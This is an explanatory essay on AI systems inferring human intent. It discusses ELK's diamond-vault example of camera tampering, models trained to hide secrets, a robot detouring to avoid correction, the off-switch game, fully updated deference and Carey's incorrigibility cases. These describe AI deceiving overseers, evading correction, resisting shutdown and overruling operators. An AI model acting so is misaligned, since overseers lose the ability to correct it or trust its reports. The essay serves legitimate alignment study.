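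Inferring what people meant is difficult because they make mistakes. Christiano writes that the model of error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Suppose an analyst is tired by late afternoon and misses 1 tank in 20. A perfect model of her misses the same tanks. To do better than she does, a system must identify which of her answers to discard, and it can't learn that by predicting her more accurately.

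A simple model of error may be good enough for tanks, because the analyst is trying to find them and someone can drive into the forest and check. Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains like this, where people behave roughly rationally, and gives driving from one place to another as an example. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. If an official approves a city plan with wide roads and few parks, she may like driving, or she may have failed to imagine living in the city.

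He doesn't expect psychology to supply the missing model easily. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. Progress in cognitive science might answer the question, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

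This limits his optimism but doesn't contradict his comment on Arbital, because a system can predict what a person would say about a new image without separating her goals from her errors. His approval-directed agent doesn't have to separate them either. But a design that infers what people really want, and then pursues it better than they could, needs a good predictor, the right motivation, and an account of human error, which nobody has written.

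### Cases the speaker never considered

Philosophers have asked whether there is always a fact about what someone meant, even if we could look directly into their mind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

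Dice never occurred to the speaker, yet his complaint is fair, and most people would say that he is reporting what he meant, not changing his request. His meaning somehow covered a case he had never considered. A system that searched his thoughts at the moment he spoke would find nothing about dice, but it would be wrong to conclude that he had left the matter open.

In other cases, the meaning may really be unsettled. Wittgenstein says that we don't know the boundaries of the word "game" because nobody has drawn any. We can draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable before we did. He says he couldn't accept a sharp boundary drawn by someone else as the one he had always had in mind, since he hadn't wanted to draw one at all. He compares this to making a sharp copy of a blurred picture. Several sharp rectangles could match a blurred red one, but if the colours run together completely,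 a circle or a heart would match as well as a rectangle. He thinks that people looking for exact definitions in ethics or aesthetics are in this position. If he is right, there may be no exact boundary of "good" for a machine to learn.

A system may give "tank" a 55% chance for the wooden decoy at the edge of the forest because the analyst has a definite purpose that the system doesn't know. Or her purpose may never have settled whether a decoy counts as a tank, in which case better inference won't find an answer. Asking her is useful in both cases, but in the second she would be deciding what to count as a tank rather than reporting what she already meant.

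Saul Kripke pressed the doubt much further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The sceptic lets you appeal to anything in your past behaviour or your mind and asks which fact shows that you meant plus.

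As in the tank example, plus and quus are two candidate concepts that agree on all the training examples. One reply is that you were always disposed to say 125, so a good enough predictor would have known that you meant plus. Kripke answers that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If what people meant were determined only by what they would say, a person who regularly forgot to carry would be correctly following some peculiar rule of his own. We can call his answer a mistake only if we already know which rule he meant. This problem is very similar to separating Anna's wants from her errors.

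Kripke also rejects the reply that plus is simpler. He argues that simplicity can help choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann, who show only that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to determine what someone wants.

However, an argument this general gives no special reason to worry about machines. If it shows that a system can't know what an analyst means by "tank", it also shows that her colleagues can't, yet they work with her without difficulty. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, the community says that someone means plus when his answers agree with its own often enough. By that standard, 125 is correct because practically everybody who has learned arithmetic would say so. Competent speakers would also agree about the dice and the tank under cloud, but they might well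 disagree about the decoy.

### How far shared expectations go

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people do infer what others want, and that different observers often reach the same conclusion. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share expectations about what others are likely to want and which behaviour counts as a mistake.

A system could learn much about these expectations from what people write about each other. It could predict that most people would say Anna has a weak will, and that hardly anyone would suggest she hates cake and is trying to make herself miserable. The system must also assume that such judgements are a guide to what Anna wants. Designers have to supply this assumption, because no amount of data about what people say can establish that those people are right. But the assumption is modest, and it makes the theorem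 much less alarming for everyday instructions.

Relying on human judgement works less well where people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave people a choice between gambles on which standard theory and common intuition disagree. Participants differed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A system that relies on human judgement therefore has to choose whose judgement to use, and under what conditions.

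A reader of Armstrong's post added that people mainly understand others who differ little from them, because they spend most of their time with people like themselves. Shared expectations are therefore more dependable for requests like "show the children a game", where almost everyone would agree, than for the unfamiliar outcomes a powerful system might bring about.

### What speech adds

Anna can also tell the system, "I want fruit but I can't resist cake." That separates her goal from her weakness, which years of observing her lunches could not do. People now mostly instruct AI systems in language, so an argument about silent behaviour may seem irrelevant.

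In the theorem, though, speaking is an action, so Anna's policy already includes everything she would say in reply to any question. An anti-rational Anna who wanted to be understood would say things that misled people. Her words help only if the system assumes that she is generally sincere and knows what she wants.

That assumption is easy to state and usually reasonable, so this reply is fairly strong, though it is weaker for large questions. In one online discussion, a participant considered a design that would treat everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The person whose proposal had inspired the design replied that people are almost certainly mistaken about that too.

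Listeners also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published a model of this in 2012, building on Grice's idea that speakers are cooperative. Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who can use only one word says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have left no doubt. The listener therefore leans towards the blue square.

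The model makes this exact. A literal listener who hears "blue" has a 1/2 chance of picking either blue object, and one who hears "circle" is certain to pick the circle. The model's speaker chooses each word in proportion to how well it would guide such a listener. To indicate the circle, she says "blue" with a probability of 1/3 and "circle" with a probability of 2/3. To indicate the blue square, she says "blue" or "square" with a probability of 1/2 each, since both are equally vague. If the listener starts with no preference between the objects, Bayes' rule gives

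P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

The listener has learned something from a word the speaker didn't use. This inference relies on the speaker having considered a choice between words, which Wittgenstein's example lacks.

Suppose that 95% of people who ask for a children's game would object to gambling. Among people who had thought about dice, perhaps 40% of those who object to gambling would not mention dice, trusting the listener's common sense, while 95% of those who don't object would not mention them. A listener who assumes that the speaker had thought about dice will take his silence as a sign that he doesn't mind, and will raise the estimated chance that he would accept gambling from 5% to about 11%, which is the wrong direction. If the speaker had never thought about dice, he would have said nothing either way, so the chance stays at 5%.

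The listener can rule out the dice because of the starting figure of 95%, which reflects a shared expectation about adults and children that the listener had before anyone spoke. For the decoy, the listener starts with close to even odds. If the analyst never thought about decoys, her silence about them doesn't change those odds.

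## Is the predicted human answer the same as what was meant?

Christiano treats a good forecast of what a person would say as a good guide to what she meant. This holds for a tank under cloud, because the analyst can see the tank and knows why she wants tanks found. But even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead a system if the person can't see what matters, if the question steers her, or if she would change her mind after more thought.

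### A camera that shows a safe diamond

Christiano himself co-wrote the best-known example of a person who can't see what matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part forecasts how people would rate that footage, and the AI carries out the actions with the highest forecast rating. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera falsely shows it still on its pedestal. People shown this footage would say that the diamond was safe, so the forecast of their answer is correct.

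The predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have forecast the false picture. Christiano and his co-authors therefore want to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions about what the predictor has worked out. The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly when they aren't. But this training could produce either of two reporters. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own picture of the vault into terms people use. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, they would answer like this:

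| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | a photograph with visible tape | no | no |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect false picture | the diamond | yes | no |

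Developers can label the plain theft and the taped photograph reliably, but they would label the perfect false picture wrongly. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer on every case with a reliable label, so those cases leave an inductive ambiguity between "what is true" and "what a person would believe". Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and miss the theft in 50 of them, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,950.

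Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a possible failure for each. For example, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera and label the cases from what he knows. That would catch a reporter that simulates a casual viewer, but not one that simulates a thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of and still misses one based on physics that no human knows. Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator needs a model of a person while a translator only needs something like a dictionary. But if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way, the dictionary might be longer than the model of the person. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in a single conceivable case, so their counterexamples show that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often training would go wrong.

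The vault example is consistent with Christiano's comment on Arbital. He and his co-authors count a model as understanding a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical version of it. Such a model could predict that people would say "no" if they had seen the thief, so the failure is one of motivation, not knowledge. But the example shows that developers can't always supply the right motivation by rewarding answers that look right to them.

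Soares had described a simpler case in 2015. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. Her AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. If it reports in either case that the friend is safe, and she trusts it, she may prefer the second option, because she gets the same good news and a better life. Most people would be appalled if they knew what had happened. The approval-directed agent that Christiano calls Arthur would make the same mistake if it predicted only how its overseer would rate the report, and it would also have a reason to keep him from finding out.

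### Questions that change the answer

In Christiano's original example, somebody has to choose the two classifications that the person sees. The system gives the wooden decoy a 55% chance of "tank", but the forecast might be 95% "yes" if the question were "Does this look like a tank?" and 5% "yes" if it were "Should a pilot attack this?" The analyst would be answering truthfully each time. A choice between "tank" and "not a tank" also leaves out what she may want most, a separate list of decoys. The forecast therefore depends on the wording as well as on the analyst and the picture, and the system can't choose a wording well unless it already knows something about her purpose.

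As Soares pointed out, asking someone a real question also changes them. An analyst who had never thought about decoys will have a view on them once somebody asks. Predicting her answer leaves the real analyst unchanged, but the question can still influence the predicted answer, because it is the answer she would give after hearing the question. If the system favours a particular label, it can search a hundred wordings for the one most likely to get that label from her.

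The danger is greater if the system looks for arguments as well as wordings. Soares considers a system that searches for moral arguments its operators would find convincing and would later be glad to have heard. In ordinary life, an argument that convinces intelligent sceptics is often sound, but a very powerful search might find arguments that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Suppose 999,990 of a million possible arguments are sound and convince at most 80% of people, while ten are unsound and convince 99%. A system that chose the most convincing argument would choose an unsound one, even though nearly all of them are sound.

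The system also can't just ask its operator whether the argument is sound. If the argument is unsound but extremely persuasive, she will say it is sound because it has persuaded her. The same applies if someone asks a superintelligent system for a paper that leaves readers feeling they fully understand the problem of consciousness. Nobody knows how many such arguments exist, or how powerful a search would have to be to find one. A system that only labels photographs has little need to look for them.

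### What people say now and what they would say on reflection

Even a well-informed person facing a fair question may later change her answer. She might say today that the suffering of farm animals hardly matters, and the opposite after a year of reading and argument. If she asks an AI to help make the world better, it isn't obvious which answer the AI should use.

Soares thinks a system that does what its operators mean may be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions. He doubts it is enough when the operators don't know what they intend, as when someone asks for whatever she would want if she knew more and had more time to think. One approach is to model the operator and extrapolate her views towards what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together.

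This difference explains part of the argument over GPT-4. One participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, which GPT-4 could report. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the result of idealised deliberation, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The participant thought finding this result would take original moral thinking, which would be about as hard as inventing new ideas in science and well beyond GPT-4. He also wasn't sure the idea of such a result was coherent.

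Barnett agreed that a fully autonomous superintelligence might need the idealised version. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised building AI for limited tasks first, and that such a system needs only enough of people's values to do its task without terrible side effects. He thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on that narrower problem. This seems a fair reply, though it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other objection, that a system can predict either kind of value without preferring it.

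When an analyst labels an image, the answer she gives now will usually match the one she would give after careful thought, so Christiano's argument is strongest for limited tasks. Extending it to everything people value requires predicting answers that nobody has given yet.

### Predicting a better-informed person

A defender of Christiano can reply that in all these cases the system should have predicted what the analyst would say if she knew what the system knows, if nobody had manipulated her, and if she had taken time to think. This is a good reply to the simpler examples. An owner who knew about the false picture would say that the diamond was gone, and an operator who knew about her friend would be furious. Predicting either reaction takes little insight into people.

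It does make the inference harder, though. To forecast an informed answer, the system has to choose what to tell the person and express it in terms she understands, as the direct translator does. If 1,000 facts bear on a decision and she can take in only 20, the choice of 20 may decide her answer. For long reflection, the system has no examples to learn from, because nobody has recorded what people conclude after a century of careful thought. Calling an answer "unmanipulated" also requires a standard for which influences are legitimate, which is another normative assumption.

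The reply also brings back the ambiguity from the vault example, because "what she will say" and "what she would say if she knew" give the same answer in every case that developers can label reliably. The problem is therefore still one of motivation, as Christiano said, but the reply makes it harder for developers to tell whether they have solved it.

Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to avoid predicting the results of reflection in any detail. A person judges only what happens to her over the next day, such as whether she has eaten and is unhurt. She uses this to choose the possible version of herself tomorrow that she would most trust to decide for her. That version chooses the next, and so on, until a version far along the chain is wise enough to judge the system's actions. The system needn't know what she will think about ethics. It can guess that she will be unhappy if people have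 lost control of their future, so it should keep them safe and their options open.

Small errors could build up along the chain. If each daily choice had an independent 1% chance of putting the chain permanently off course, it would have only about a 37% chance of staying on course for 100 days. The sketch's justification for accepting this risk is that people already face it, since their choices today affect who they are tomorrow.

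Manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips, through steps that each look fine to her. She could easily have seen a different advertisement, and in nearly all of those futures she would think making paperclips was a bad idea. The system could therefore average over futures that look equally good to her now, and discount a conclusion that appears in only one of them. Christiano and colleagues would also have someone outside each possible future judge it, so that the system gains nothing by making the people inside it easy to please.

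They acknowledge a problem with their own use of averaging. Suppose people slowly go mad in any air but the normal mixture. If the system averages over many mixtures, madness will look like people's considered view, with sanity as the exception. So the system also needs information about which conditions people need in order to think well. They call the approach their best guess and leave much of it unresolved.

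### Working out what an evaluator believed

Another approach keeps the uninformed answer but interprets it in light of what the person believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A system that accounted for this mistaken belief could learn from their approval that grasping is good and ignore the trick.

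In their model, *f*(*x*) is a list of numbers giving how much of each relevant feature a behaviour *x* really has, *b*(*o*) is the corresponding list that a person believes in after an observation *o*, and *r* gives how much she values each feature. Then

rating she gives = *b*(*o*) · *r*, and true value to her = *f*(*x*) · *r*,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

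One of their examples is about computer code with security vulnerabilities. Here is a cut-down version with invented ratings:

| Code | What it contains | What the evaluator believes it contains | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid code with a vulnerability | valid code | 3 |
| B | valid code with a vulnerability | valid code with a vulnerability | −2 |

A learner that assumes she saw everything has two ratings for what looks like the same thing, and might settle on their average, 0.5. A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs can infer from A that she gives valid code 3, and from B that she subtracts 5 for a vulnerability. It can then score A at −2, although she rated it 3. But if she had seen only A, the learner could infer nothing about vulnerabilities from her rating, because any value for them would fit, including one that rewards adding them.

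Similarly, in the general case, some changes to *r* may leave every rating the same, and the ambiguity disappears if none of them alters the true value of any possible behaviour. This is guaranteed if every list *f*(*x*) can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists *b*(*o*). In practice, the evaluator must recognise each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. The result therefore helps with the robot hand but not with tampering that no human could recognise. It also requires that values add up in this simple way and that the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, or at least has a model rich enough to represent them.

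Lang and Forré speculate that a large AI model could supply those beliefs. Designers might ask it to think about an observation as a typical human evaluator would, then read the beliefs from its internal activity. They admit that a model might imitate a person's words without its internal activity changing to match.

### Recent attempts to find out what models know

There is some evidence for that worry. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to score statements from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). Training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time. Yet the scores of false claims that the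 character would have believed rose by only 0.05, and the model defended such claims only 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may track something like plausibility instead of belief, but the result suggests that a model can give someone else's answer while keeping a different one internally, as the vault example supposes. It also counts against the idea that a simple instruction would make the model's internal activity match an evaluator's beliefs.

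Extracting the internal answer is difficult when nobody can check it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from easy labelled questions and methods that use no labels. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. No method was reliable when something like the character's agreement was more prominent in the model than truth, and combining methods helped only partly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that probes trained on simple facts worked on other simple facts but poorly on harder ones. The simplest training method for the vault relies on this kind of generalisation from easy questions to hard ones.

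Researchers have had more success with secrets they planted themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, but to deny knowing it. A second model then tried to discover the secret. One of the most helpful methods was to start the first model's reply with words like "My secret is" and let it continue. Reading the first model's internal activity also helped, though less. But the second model knew what sort of secret to look for and people could easily understand the answer, neither of which is true of a trick based on unknown physics.

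*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes something closer to a reporter, a language model trained to answer plain questions about another model's internal activity. Training one further on the secrets it should reveal may be unsafe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that this can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts.

Sometimes a model doesn't have the information it needs to infer the answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the right answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun. This was a made-up personal taste that nobody told the model about, and a method that had worked on other tasks did no better than guessing. The model would have to ask about a taste like that, however well developers extract what it already knows.

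Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested something close to the defender's reply. They described a flawed evaluator to a model in each training example, then asked it to answer for a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, the model checked one-digit sums for evaluators who rewarded it, to varying degrees, for agreeing with wrong answers. When they described an evaluator who gave no credit for this, the model accepted wrong answers 22% of the time on average, against 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve. The less suggestible evaluators in training had also rewarded rejecting a wrong sum more than accepting it, so the model didn't have to work out from bad feedback alone that honesty could be rewarded.

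In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the labels and 82% before any of this training. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted articles.

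## Would a system that wants to follow the intended meaning ask?

A system that predicts an analyst's answer well and is willing to act on it still has to decide whether to ask her. Asking takes her time, but acting on a wrong reading may do her much more harm. Decision theorists weigh the two using the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting, compared with acting now.

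### What an answer is worth

Suppose an instruction has two plausible readings. Acting on the right one is worth 10, acting on the wrong one is worth −200, and asking costs 2. Assume that the answer always reveals the right reading. If the system gives its preferred reading a probability *p*, then

value of acting = 10*p* − 200(1 − *p*), and value of asking = 10 − 2 = 8.

At 90% confidence, acting has an expected value of 9 − 20 = −11, so the system asks. The answer raises the expected value from −11 to 10, a gain of 21, which is far more than the 2 lost by asking. If the system could also do nothing, for a value of 0, the answer would add only 10, but the system would still ask. Acting and asking are equally good when *p* is 208/210, or about 99.05%, and above that the system acts without asking.

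A second system has the same beliefs but counts a misreading as only −5. At 90% confidence, acting is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the system goes ahead.

Both systems have noticed the ambiguity, and their forecasts are identical. Better forecasts wouldn't make the second system ask, since more confidence would give it more reason to act. If the analyst would rate a misreading at −200, the second system lacks her view of how bad the mistake would be, or any reason to act on that view. The example supports Christiano's separation of motivation from capability, at least for a system whose confidence is accurate. Unlike either system, a KWIK learner abstains without weighing the drawbacks of asking.

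### A robot that takes a detour

Designers can also accidentally build a system that avoids answers. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a robot that has to deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants it at home and a 40% chance she wants it at the office. One of the robot's routes home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees it going the wrong way, she can correct it.

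The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and takes whatever action scores highest on it. That function currently gives 1 for home and 0 for the office. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so it rates that route at 0.6. A detour that avoids her is worth 1 minus a penalty for the extra distance. The robot will therefore take the detour to avoid being corrected whenever that penalty is less than 0.4.

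One of Christiano's two remedies is to treat what the user wants as a fixed but unknown fact that the robot can gather evidence about. The route past the restaurant is then worth 1, because she will correct a mistake, and the detour is worth at most 0.6. This works only if the robot's goal takes account of what it will observe in future. If the goal is based only on past observations, the robot prefers the detour again.

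The other remedy is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about process. If asked whether the robot should avoid her to escape correction, the user would predictably say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where she wants her parcels. Christiano considers both remedies viable, and writes that he became much more optimistic about controlling AI once he took the second more seriously. The two remedies give a system quite different reasons to ask, and the difference matters once the system has little left to learn.

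### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is the best-known analysis of the first remedy. A robot aims to maximise value for a person, but it doesn't know *U*, the value of its plan to her. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

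Take a plan worth 10 with a probability of 90% and −200 with a probability of 10%:

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational person | 10 | 0 | 9 |

In general, let π(*U*) be the probability that she allows a plan of value *U*. The robot's incentive to wait is

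Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. In the table, Δ is 9 − 0 = 9. A rational person allows a plan when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

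The result depends on her decision carrying information about *U*. If lightning were as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to it. A robot that treats the person as another random part of its surroundings therefore has no reason to let her switch it off.

The game also has no penalty for waiting. If the bad outcome is only −5, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is still worth 9, so the robot waits. With a penalty of 2, waiting would be worth 7 and the robot would act. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan in a 2021 interview that some of this penalty is unavoidable, because people have to do mental work to decide what they want. So even in an ideal arrangement, the robot would not learn all of the person's preferences.

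### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car has a fairly clear idea of what it should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would be weak evidence of whether the car was doing it.

Suppose a person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. For the plan in the table, waiting is worth 9 − 29*e*, so the robot switches itself off if she errs more than about 31% of the time. If a bad plan would lose only 5, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5*e* and acting is worth 8.5, so the robot acts without waiting for anyone who errs more than about 5% of the time. The amount of human error the robot tolerates thus depends heavily on how bad it expects its own mistakes to be.

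For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off has an exact form:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to wait when it is uncertain and her judgement is good, and less when it strongly expects her to overrule a confident guess.

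Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, much as the original did, that with people of limited rationality the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that a system of this kind respects shutdown. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what she has observed. Both conditions will often fail with real operators, for instance when an operator has read a warning that the system hasn't seen.

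Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what its customers wanted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Fully updated deference

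Yudkowsky raised an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. If a system defers only because it has something to learn from people, it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to. It may also anticipate this and resist shutdown earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

Suppose a system thinks that three goals are equally likely to be what people want. It can score 100 on any one of them, but only by scoring 0 on the other two. If people switched it off and carried on alone, they would score 40 on the right goal. Guessing now is worth about 33, so the system prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could also refuse to be switched off, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue it. If watching lowers the score by 5, that is worth 95. The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the person's decision about the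 switch is the only source of information in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide.

If one of the three goals is what people want, they end up with 95 instead of 40 and have little to complain about. The danger comes when none of the three is what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a system that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. People try to persuade it to shut down on the grounds that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them, they say red, and it makes red paperclips. Their answer was true and the system used it correctly, but the question concerned only a detail of a wrong concept, as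 did the tank classifier's questions about the brightness of random pixels.

The post also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell thought the example was based on a misunderstanding of his proposal. A system could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given every other goal zero probability. His systems would start with a weak prior, a broad spread of initial probabilities, and narrow it gradually while acting cautiously and asking permission. He also asked what was wrong with refusing and watching if watching was guaranteed to be harmless. If it wasn't, the system would have a reason to ask about that too.

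Yudkowsky replied that a system stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting, which happens well before it is certain. It then maximises the average of whatever goals remain. He expected that average to be far from real human values under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down.

Russell's weak prior removes the crude version of the problem, in which the right goal has no probability. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that a system could give the right goal some probability, learn everything it can from people's behaviour, and still favour a wrong goal that started with a higher probability.

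Russell also replied that if the system ends up with a goal that is only 0.1% off, meaning people get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they could by themselves. That seems right, but it assumes a small loss, whereas Yudkowsky claims the loss would be enormous. Neither offered a way to estimate it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

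Other replies accept Yudkowsky's reasoning but question how much it matters. One participant in an online discussion thought it sets an impossible standard, under which a rational system must let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they are confused. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was truly gone, nobody would need an off switch. He added that people's preferences may drift, in which case the system always has more to learn. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit.

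Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about the goal can't, in the end, avoid the basic difficulties of learning what people value. He is also less excited than Russell about such uncertainty. People obviously don't want to be killed, so realistic doubt about their wishes would hardly explain why a system killed them. But he thinks a system could plausibly learn narrower preferences, such as people's desire to be able to correct it, well enough that the problem wouldn't matter much.

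### When the system's model is wrong

Researchers have studied several cases in which a system's model leaves something out, including one in a set of experiments that Hadfield-Menell described to Filan. In each round, a person sees ten possible actions and orders the robot to take one, and the robot can obey or choose another. If the robot knows which features of an action matter to her and only has to learn how much each one matters, it does better by sometimes overruling her than by always obeying, because it gradually learns what she wants despite her mistakes. But if it doesn't know about some of the features, it can become confidently wrong.

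Suppose a delivery robot measures only time and fuel. Its owner orders it to take a road that is slower and uses more fuel, because the faster one passes a school at closing time. No combination of preferences about time and fuel explains her choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake and overrules her. Filan asked whether a robot could tell an irrational person from one who knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell said that in some cases it can't, for much the same reason that a person's goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

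*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra ones make it more obedient. Designers who are unsure which features to include should therefore err toward too many. A robot that has the right features and uses a standard estimation method should nearly always obey the first order it receives. The paper therefore proposes that if a robot calculates that it should disobey its first order, it is probably missing a feature and should simply obey from then on.

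An error in the reward function itself can do more damage. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a system choosing between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer gets a sign wrong, so the system believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are better than 1, so the system has no reason to listen to anybody and takes the risky plan. In half of these cases, 5% of the total, the result is −50. That alone lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the best possible payoff of 2.

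Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it either. If programmers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can order the safe plan and stop any system that ignores her, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can find a way around the point at which she could stop it, the losses return. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, the system always shuts down and is useless. If the reward exactly matches what it would lose by shutting down, the system is indifferent, so even a slight benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

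Another of his examples bears directly on Christiano's argument. A system treats two actions, one better than the other, as a single action and always performs the worse one. Its predictions of what the person will do appear right every time, because its description of her choices leaves out the difference. Checking the accuracy of those predictions would not reveal the problem, even if the better action were shutting down. So a system can predict people very well by its own standard and still fail to detect that there is anything to ask.

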